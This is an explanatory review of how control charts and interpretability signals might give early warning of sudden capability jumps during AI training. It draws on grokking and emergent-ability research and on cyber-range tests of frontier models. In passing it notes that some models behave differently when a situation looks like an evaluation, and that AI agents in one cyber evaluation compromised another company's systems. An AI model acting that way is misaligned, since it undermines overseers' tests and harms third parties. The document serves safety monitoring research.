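# Control-chart early warnings for capability jumps during AI training: internal signals, false alarms and detection delay

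## What an early warning inside a training run would have to do

A control chart is a graph of repeated measurements, with limits that mark how far they normally stray. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s. When a point falls outside the limits, someone checks the machine. Researchers might be able to make a similar chart for artificial intelligence. They would measure a neural network's internal mechanisms during training, and an alarm would sound when those mechanisms began to change in a way that usually comes before a new ability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that where a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, monitoring the mechanism can flag the ability earlier than any test of behaviour.

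A capability jump is an abrupt rise in what a model can do, over a short stretch of training or from one model to a larger one. Dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, are hardest to prepare for when they appear suddenly.

### Inside a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how wrong those predictions are. In each training step, the training program runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Researchers measure a run's progress in steps or in tokens processed.

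Developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Some publish them, and public collections such as Pythia have let outside researchers follow a model's development after the fact. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seeds show how much training varies when nothing important has changed. In work that Barez and colleagues review, capabilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

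Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, two attention heads can form a circuit that continues repeated text. After "A B C A B", they find the earlier "A B" and raise the probability of "C".

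An early warning would have to chart more than the loss, which developers already track. The loss is an average over everything the model predicts, and one skill makes up a very small part of it. Most abrupt changes in single skills are too small to show in the loss, according to Barez and colleagues, so a smooth loss curve does not show that every skill has changed gradually.

### Leading and lagging indicators

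A leading indicator changes before the event of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For example, a machine breakdown is a lagging indicator of damage to a bearing, the part that holds a turning shaft in place. Vibration is a leading indicator of the breakdown because even a small crack in the bearing shakes the housing well before the machine fails.

The Center for Intelligent Maintenance Systems at the University of Cincinnati ran bearings until they failed and published the vibration recordings. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) describes one test, which ran from 12 to 19 February 2004 with four bearings on a shaft turning at 2,000 revolutions per minute under a load of 6,000 pounds. *Software Framework for Tribotronic Systems* (2019) lists 984 measurements over 6 days and 20 hours, and a fault in the outer ring of one bearing. The sensors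 recorded about one second of vibration every ten minutes. In *Non-parametric Ensemble Empirical Mode Decomposition for extracting weak features* (2023), the overall strength of the vibration starts to rise at reading 534. The remaining 450 readings cover 75 hours, so the rise began about three days before the test ended.

That upturn is easy to find on a finished recording, but an engineer watching the readings arrive would have needed more of them to rule out an ordinary fluctuation. A leading indicator also does not have to climb steadily. *A procedure for assessing of machine health index data prediction quality* (2025) analyses another of the Cincinnati tests, in which vibration rose with the first surface damage, fell as the rolling contact wore the damaged spot smooth, and rose again when the damage spread.

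Maintenance engineers call the time between a detectable defect and the loss of function the P-F interval, from "potential failure" to "functional failure". At functional failure, the machine may still be turning, but it no longer does its job to the required standard. The trade magazine Pumps & Systems explains that knowing the interval lets the user decide how often to measure. Ludeca's *How to best determine vibration monitoring intervals for critical machinery*, a company blog post, gives half the interval as the typical spacing. For the bearing above, that would mean a reading about every 37 hours, leaving at least as long again to find the fault and replace the part. The same reasoning applies to how often a developer saves and measures checkpoints.

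A capability test on a checkpoint measures how many of a set of tasks the model completes, so it can detect a skill only after the skill has arrived. Before then, the score is close to zero whether the skill is a day away or will never come. Barez and colleagues argue that if a capability can appear with a little more training, testing intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model. Such tests can also miss a skill the model already has, since some models behave differently in situations that look like an evaluation.

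### A recent jump in cyber capability

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a clear case of a jump in a dangerous capability. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on the hardest so far, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

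*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the cyber range Zero Energy. Its successor GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. The article puts the median time and cost of a solution at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute that built the range had spent five months on it, and its chief executive wrote that the staff had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

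The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol's failures is still large, but its size depends on the test. The security company Irregular found a much smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

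OpenAI's announcements about its model Astra show the problem with relying on a lagging indicator. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that tests of Astra "over the past few days" had shown significant advances. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but the model that needed the stricter security already existed. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold.

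All of this concerns a jump between models, which is a separate question from a jump within one training run. Results for three releases cannot show whether the skill appeared within a few days of training or grew over months. The closest public case of a jump within a run is weak. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the institute's finding that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for an earlier version. With only 10 attempts each, two models that both succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in roughly one in four comparisons.

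Developers cannot easily predict from the training plan when a jump will come either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, there may be no particular stage of training at which to start looking for a jump.

### Signal, chart, threshold and response

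A monitor for a training run has four parts. One is a signal, a number computed from the network's internals at every checkpoint. The signal could be a progress measure, which changes gradually as a mechanism forms, before the behaviour changes. The best-known examples come from grokking, in which a small network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The signal could also measure a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the capability and is needed for it. Any signal's values have to be comparable across checkpoints. This is difficult because internal representations drift during training, and a detector fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another.

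The chart compares the signal with its usual variation. Statisticians call a process "in control" when its measurements show only that variation. In a factory, this often means that readings scatter around a constant level. Nearly everything changes during a healthy training run, so the chart needs a description of ordinary change before it can detect unusual change. The threshold sets how large or how lasting a departure from the ordinary pattern must be to raise an alarm.

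The response might be to save checkpoints more often, run targeted capability tests, tighten security around the model or pause the run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that technical staff and executives should agree on response protocols before events cross a critical threshold. It borrows a warning method from the intelligence agencies, with levels from 0 to 5. Its seven indicators are all behaviours, such as deception or acquiring resources without authorisation. OpenAI's framework also combines a threshold and a response with tests of what the model can do. Organisations therefore already have working versions of a threshold and a response, but they lack an internal signal and a chart to judge it by.

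### Gap, detection delay and lead time

Three moments matter for timing. The last of them, the event, is the moment when behaviour first crosses a fixed criterion for having the capability. For a cyber range, the criterion might be success in at least half of all attempts. Here is an invented run:

| Training step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | The internal signal begins to change |
| 46,000 | The monitor raises an alarm |
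| 60,000 | The event: the model first meets the criterion |

The gap is the training time between the first change in the signal and the event, here 20,000 steps. The detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm, 6,000 steps. What remains is the lead time, the time between the alarm and the event:

lead time = gap − detection delay = 20,000 − 6,000 = 14,000 steps

The gap depends on the network and the choice of signal, while the delay depends largely on the monitor. A stricter threshold usually lengthens the delay, and so do widely spaced checkpoints. If the developer of this invented run had saved a checkpoint only every 25,000 steps, the first measurement after the change would have come at step 50,000, and the monitor could not have detected the change before then. If the delay is longer than the gap, the lead time is negative and the alarm comes after the capability.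 A positive lead time is useful only if it gives people enough time to check the alarm and act on it.

### Missed jumps and false alarms

A monitor can fail by missing a jump, or by raising so many false alarms that people ignore it when a real jump happens.

Researchers can count false alarms per unit of time or per training run. If a monitor raises a false alarm once every 1,000 checkpoints on average when nothing has changed, statisticians say its average run length is 1,000. The false-alarm rate per run is the share of runs without the capability in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. If each checkpoint carries the same independent risk, this monitor will raise a false alarm in about 10% of runs with 100 checkpoints and about 63% of runs with 1,000. Watching 20 independent signals, each with that same risk, raises the rate for 100-checkpoint runs to 86%. To measure the rate per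 run, researchers need enough negative runs, which are training runs in which the capability never appears.

False alarms are a bigger problem when dangerous jumps are rare. If 5 of 100 runs contain a dangerous jump, a monitor that catches all 5 but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other runs will raise nine or ten false alarms, so about two in three of its alarms will be false.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. Barez and colleagues describe an easy case, forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text. A miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run, so the priority is to avoid misses. A false alarm that stops a large run is more serious. OpenAI reports that it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in 2026, after AI agents in a cyber evaluation had compromised another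 company's systems. An upward turn on a chart would be a much weaker reason to stop, at least until the chart's warnings had proved reliable.

Whether control charts can work inside a training run therefore depends on whether some internal signal changes early enough to leave time to act, and reliably enough to avoid too many false alarms. Nearly all the evidence so far is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress. Researchers took a finished model, worked out the mechanism behind a skill, and then traced it back through the saved checkpoints, so they already knew what had happened and where to look.

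## How abrupt capability jumps are, and whether anything changes first

Whether anything measurable changes before the behaviour does depends on where the jump comes from:

| Source of the jump | What happens in training | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The metric | The model improves steadily, but the score hides it | Use a smoother score |
| A gradual mechanism | The mechanism grows steadily, then behaviour changes suddenly | Chart the mechanism and warn early |
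| An abrupt mechanism | Mechanism and behaviour change almost together | Very little |

Many studies on this question compare finished models of different sizes. Their results only partly apply to a single training run, because a larger model is a different network, not a later checkpoint of a smaller one.

### Jumps made by the scoring rule

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. The debate was about "emergent abilities", skills that small models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly had. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting a single token right should rise smoothly too. Many tests, however, give credit only when the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance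 of getting all L tokens of an answer right is p to the power L. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves in every row, but its exact-match score stays near zero before rising sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with p = 0.5 answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real models are not independent, but their measurements followed the same pattern.

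They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they grew. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size when the answers were longer. The jump disappeared when the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had listed.

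The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. The cyber range The Last Ones, for instance, takes 32 steps. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would complete all 32 in 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would complete them in 52% of attempts. A developer who counted completed steps would see this improvement coming without looking inside the network.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed jumps in ability appeared to be artefacts of the analysis, and that others might be real.

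### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Later work found sharp changes in continuous scores as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports three measures for intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval: accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain value. If that value were the same for every model, a developer could use the loss curve to estimate when a jump would happen, but only for skills that earlier models had acquired, because the value for a new skill would be unknown.

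*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks with sudden improvements under continuous scores, including modular arithmetic and questions on the chemical elements. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the range of the scores by the median step between them. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is too low to count as a jump, even though the last step is 70 points.

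A score can also be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task in which models unscramble words. Token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to the share of exactly correct answers. Such a score could rise on a chart for a long time without the model getting any closer to having the skill.

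### Many small jumps inside a smooth loss curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the loss falls smoothly even if skills arrive suddenly. It assumes that a model learns a very large number of separate skills, called quanta, and either has a given skill or does not. The model learns the most frequently useful skills first. The share of the text on which the k-th skill helps follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable loss that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The total loss looks like a smooth curve because each skill removes only a small part of it and the skills arrive at different times.

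One experiment used 500 puzzles. In each, the model had to say whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even, and some puzzles came up much more often than others. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on real text and found some tokens on which the loss dropped suddenly at one size. On most tokens, however, the loss improved at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that those tokens depend on several skills. They acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual and that, with only one run per size, some of the sudden drops could be noise.

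A skill that lowers the loss by 5 bits on one token in 100,000 would lower the average loss by only 0.00005 bits. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report that its vocabulary statistics changed abruptly when it went from fragments to real words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

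Michaud and colleagues also suggest that developers could forecast a skill by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. Skills that help less often should take longer to learn. These estimates could give the rough order in which skills appear, but they would not explain why models trained on the same text acquire the same skill at very different times.

### Gradual mechanisms behind sudden behaviour

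A real jump in behaviour can have a gradual cause. Suppose eight attention heads each add to the score of the correct next token, and a wrong token has a fixed score of 4. If each head contributes 0.45, the correct token scores 3.6 and the model gets the answer wrong. Raising each contribution to 0.55 brings the score to 4.4, and the model gets it right. The answer changes abruptly, although a chart of the heads' contributions would have shown them rising for some time. The best-known real example is a small network that learned modular addition, whose circuit for the task grew while its answers to new sums were still mostly wrong.

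Attention heads do seem to add up in this way, but they do not necessarily change gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network with eight heads in its second layer that learned to continue repeated patterns. The heads' effects were additive, and the researchers could remove many of them after training without harming performance. When they trained the network with only one of the eight heads switched on, it still learned the task, slightly later than the full network. The change was abrupt, and its timing depended on which head they had left on. The formation of what looks like one mechanism may therefore consist of several abrupt changes close together. A monitor that charted each head separately could catch the first of these changes, although behaviour might start to improve at the same time.

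There is some evidence that ordinary language models change internally before their behaviour changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the Pythia collection to ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to recover information such as parts of speech from a network's internal activity. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes recovered substantially more than at the start, while the models still did badly on a test of grammatical agreement. Any gap was short, however, since the models first made progress on that test between steps 100 and 1,000.

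### Attention patterns that appear at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for abrupt mechanisms. The study used Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds for each.

The experiment used four simple tasks: copying a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. The event was the first checkpoint at which the model gave that token the highest probability.

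The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the numbers, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also acquired the skills earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Since that probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

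To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They looked at attention maps, which show how much a head draws on each earlier position in the text. The experiment went as follows:

1. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention map.
2. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's map with the recorded one. The rest of the network stayed as it was.
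3. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads that had merely shifted attention to the first token of the text, which is common and seems to have little to do with the task.
4. They replaced the maps of up to 16 of the highest-ranked heads at once.

With these replacements, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. Replacing more heads recovered more, so no single head was responsible. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that came next in the original string. In the sentence about two people, a head's attention had shifted from "John" to the correct answer, "Mary".

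Before the skill appeared, the network therefore already had most of what it needed except the right attention pattern. A monitor could not use this experiment directly, because the replacement attention maps come from a later checkpoint that does not exist yet. But if a skill's attention pattern is already known from another model, a developer could try imposing a similar pattern on the current checkpoint to see how close the skill is to appearing. Baherwani and colleagues went back only one checkpoint, so their results do not show how much warning this would give.

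Choosing heads by their effect on a prompt and then testing them on that same prompt is also risky. Comparing prompts gives some reassurance. For the copying task in the largest models, the top 16 heads for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, averaged across seven seeds, though in one seed the overlap was only about 1.4 times chance.

Baherwani and colleagues note that their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks were simple. Breaking into a network requires combining many skills, and some of them may well develop more gradually than the ability to copy a string of numbers.

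### What 1,000 steps can hide

The public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, which is about 2 billion tokens. A mechanism that took 800 steps to form could be missing from one checkpoint and complete in the next. The patching experiment therefore cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one that fits between two checkpoints.

Baherwani and colleagues measured more frequently in a different experiment, training their own models with 160 million parameters and testing for the skills every ten steps. These tests measured behaviour, and the researchers did not repeat the patching at that spacing, so the results cannot show whether the attention patterns had been building up beforehand.

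The timing is easier to see in a simpler task, where a one-layer network had to work out which 3 of 16 input bits determined each output bit. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops, as it learned one output bit after another. Around one of these drops, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the right bits. This happened as the loss fell, so it gave no useful warning, though another internal measurement might have changed earlier.

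Experiments on the same kind of task show that attention held learning back. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the relevant bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. In a second synthetic task, longer inputs lengthened the flat stretch before any learning, and the same kind of nudge almost eliminated that stretch.

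Even a short build-up might be useful if developers measured often enough. A gap of 500 steps is about 0.35% of a Pythia run, or less than eight hours of a 90-day run with the same number of steps. Measuring every ten steps would give the monitor about 50 readings in that time, though people would still have only a few hours to respond.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Results can also vary randomly between networks of the same size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of successful runs rose much more gradually, apart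 from a sudden start once the networks had enough layers to learn the skill at all. The two groups still appeared on a continuous measure of error.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 models scored about 25% or higher. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format, which is very different from acquiring a dangerous skill.

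A single small trial run is therefore weak evidence about what the next run will do, even if only the seed changes. The variation is useful for testing a monitor, however, because the runs that fail can serve as negative runs from the same recipe.

Averages over many skills vary much less. van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five stages, based on summary measurements of the parameters. Nearly all runs went through the stages in the same order, and runs of the same size usually did so at similar times. Among the smallest models, for example, the last change of stage came at around step 108,000, with a standard deviation of 2,700 steps. This is consistent with individual skills appearing at random times, just as a smooth loss curve is consistent with many small jumps. A chart of the parameters as a whole could therefore look normal even when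 a particular skill appears early.

Two runs of the largest model left the usual path long before their test scores fell. They entered one stage too early and never made the normal move to the next. This was a leading indicator of a training failure, not of a new capability, and it was much clearer in hindsight. When van der Wal and colleagues used only the first part of a run to predict final performance, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to do so reliably.

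### Is grokking a phase transition?

Researchers often describe grokking as a phase transition, like water freezing, which in physics is a testable claim. A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system it is rounded but gets sharper as the system grows, whereas a smooth crossover stays rounded at any size. A steep curve from a single network is therefore not enough to tell the two apart.

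In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a prime number p. They treated p as the size of the system and varied the fraction of all possible sums used for training. Inside the network, they measured the logarithm of the ratio of the variation in activity along its five strongest directions to the variation along all the others. This value is high when the activity is concentrated in a few patterns.

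Bi and colleagues trained 6,500 networks, 50 for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. As the prime increased, the change from disorganised to organised activity became sharper and settled at a training fraction of about 0.4. Differences between seeds were largest near this point, and their peak kept growing with the prime, whereas in a smooth crossover the peak should level off. A second set of runs, with primes up to 397, strengthened the result. They tested only one simple formula for a smooth crossover, so a more complicated one might still fit.

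They could not determine whether the transition was continuous or first-order. In a continuous transition, fluctuations grow as the system approaches the critical point, and a monitor might detect them. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the system switches between two distinct states and may give no such sign. One statistic pointed to a first-order transition at the largest primes, but the 50 networks at each setting did not split into the two groups expected if two states had coexisted.

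The larger limitation for a training monitor is that Bi and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, varying the amount of data, not the number of steps. A network could have a sharp transition as data increases and still take thousands of steps to reorganise itself, leaving plenty of time for a warning.

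## Progress measures: what was found inside networks before they generalised

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to get new examples right only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, where small transformers filled in tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Each network trained on part of a table and had to work out the other entries. In the most extreme example, a network trained on half of a division table answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half, and it showed very little sign of generalising in the first 100,000.

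A capability test would have given no useful warning for most of that run. The wait before the network generalised was also hard to predict. On another task, where the network trained on roughly 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%.

### Hidden progress on a parity task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They used parity puzzles, in which a network must tell whether the sum of a few particular bits in a random string is odd or even. A partly correct guess about which bits matter does no better than chance, so the error usually stays flat for a long time and then falls quickly.

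Barak and colleagues' analysis suggests that the network makes steady progress during the flat stretch, as training pushes the weights of the relevant bits slightly harder than the others. The loss starts to fall only when the relevant weights have outgrown all the rest. If the network were instead searching at random among the 19,600 possible sets of three bits out of 50, it would sometimes find the right one almost immediately. In a million trials, the researchers saw no such early successes.

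"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" defines a progress measure as any function of the state of training that helps predict how much longer the run will take. One example is the largest change in any single weight since the start. A developer can compute this during the run without knowing which input bits matter, and it distinguished networks that were learning from networks trained on noise.

Random fluctuations limit how early such a signal can work. The weight of a relevant bit roughly follows a random walk with a slight drift. After t steps, the drift has moved it by βt and the random fluctuations by about σ√t, where β is the drift per step and σ is the typical size of a random step. The drift overtakes the fluctuations only after (σ/β)² steps. If the drift is a hundredth the size of a random step, that takes 10,000 steps, and a monitor using only this weight could not reliably detect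 the change much sooner.

Barak and colleagues point out that the definition also includes useless measures. If a program tries every possible set of bits in a fixed order, the step number helps to predict when it will finish, but charting that number would not be useful.

The finishing time depended mainly on the network's starting weights. Runs that started from the same weights but trained on different data finished at similar times. For these small networks, a trial run from the same starting weights would give a good forecast, but it would take as much computation as the run being forecast.

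### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a trained network computed and then went back through its training to see when that computation had appeared. The network was trained on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It was a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each training step was one epoch, a full pass through the training pairs. The run lasted 40,000 epochs and used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

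The finished network added numbers by rotating them around a circle:

1. It turned each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represented the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It added the angles of the two numbers using standard identities, such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computed cos(w(a+b−c)), which amounts to rotating back by c.
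4. It did this at five "key frequencies", with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the results. The answer with the highest total won.

If c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, and the cosine has its maximum value of 1. A single frequency would leave some near misses, but the other frequencies largely cancel them. This is how an answer that is wrong by 8 compares with the right one if all five frequencies count equally:

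| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five key frequencies made the network do worse than chance, and removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

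Both progress measures come from the same checks and start with the scores the network gives every possible answer for each pair of numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites those scores as a sum of waves.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything except a constant term and the waves in a+b at the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The paper does not specify which pairs this loss covers.
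- **Excluded loss** is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers that it had previously memorised.

They divided the run into three phases:

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
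| Loss on unseen pairs | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During memorisation, the stored answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies does little harm. During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from the stored answers to the circuit, while its training answers remain correct. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the rest of the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the circuit's answers on new pairs.

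Loss is a continuous score, so the scoring rule did not cause this jump. However, the network had partly learned the skill before the ordinary test showed it. During training, the network was more accurate when Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in its output than when they left the output intact.

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs, a fifth of the run, before the loss on unseen pairs began to drop. With a checkpoint every 100 epochs, a monitor would have had about 80 readings to detect the change. Even a detection delay of 2,000 epochs would have left a lead time of about 6,000.

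### The hindsight problem

No one could have computed either measure in this form during the original run, because the key frequencies came from the finished network. A monitor based on those five frequencies would not have worked reliably in other runs either. Four more networks, which differed only in their seeds, each used three or four frequencies, and two of them had none in common with the first network.

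There are only 56 distinct frequencies, so a developer can get round this by computing the excluded loss for each one and charting the highest value, as Nanda and colleagues mention. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. The limits would have to be wider to keep false alarms down, as with any monitor that tracks many signals at once.

This version no longer depends on the outcome of the run, but the developer must still know that the circuit will use waves. That knowledge came from taking apart an earlier network by hand. This version also requires the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs, and a skill like hacking has no such complete list of inputs.

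The timing of the jump was also hard to predict. In all five runs, memorisation was complete by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "general notion of criticality" from which to predict when the jump will come. A developer could have seen from rising excluded loss that a circuit was forming, but not how many epochs remained.

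There is also little evidence on false alarms. Nanda and colleagues show one run without weight decay, in which the network never generalised and excluded loss did not rise. The measure correctly gave no warning in that run, but estimating a false-alarm rate requires many such runs.

### Signals available during the run

Some quantities can be calculated without knowing the key frequencies or having the finished network. One is sparsity in the Fourier basis, which measures how concentrated the network's weights are on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. In their runs, the coefficient increased slowly during the first two phases and sharply only during cleanup, when the loss on unseen pairs was already dropping. A monitor would have to detect the slow increase to give an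 early warning.

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise Fourier methods as too complex and propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the vectors a network uses to represent neighbouring numbers, such as 17 and 18. It is easy to compute at any checkpoint, but they report that it changes almost identically with the test loss. This makes it convenient for a developer who has no test data, but it gives no advance notice. Under their definition, a progress measure only has to reveal whether the phenomenon is occurring, so it need not predict anything.

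The total size of the weights takes even less computation to measure. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup, so it changed early enough to be useful. But weight decay can also shrink the weights of a network that never generalises, so this measure can give false alarms.

### Competition between two circuits

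Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network would change its method when its training answers are already right. With weight decay, training in effect minimises two costs together:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers, which normally requires larger weights. An efficient circuit reaches the same confidence with smaller weights than a less efficient one, so training strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the other.

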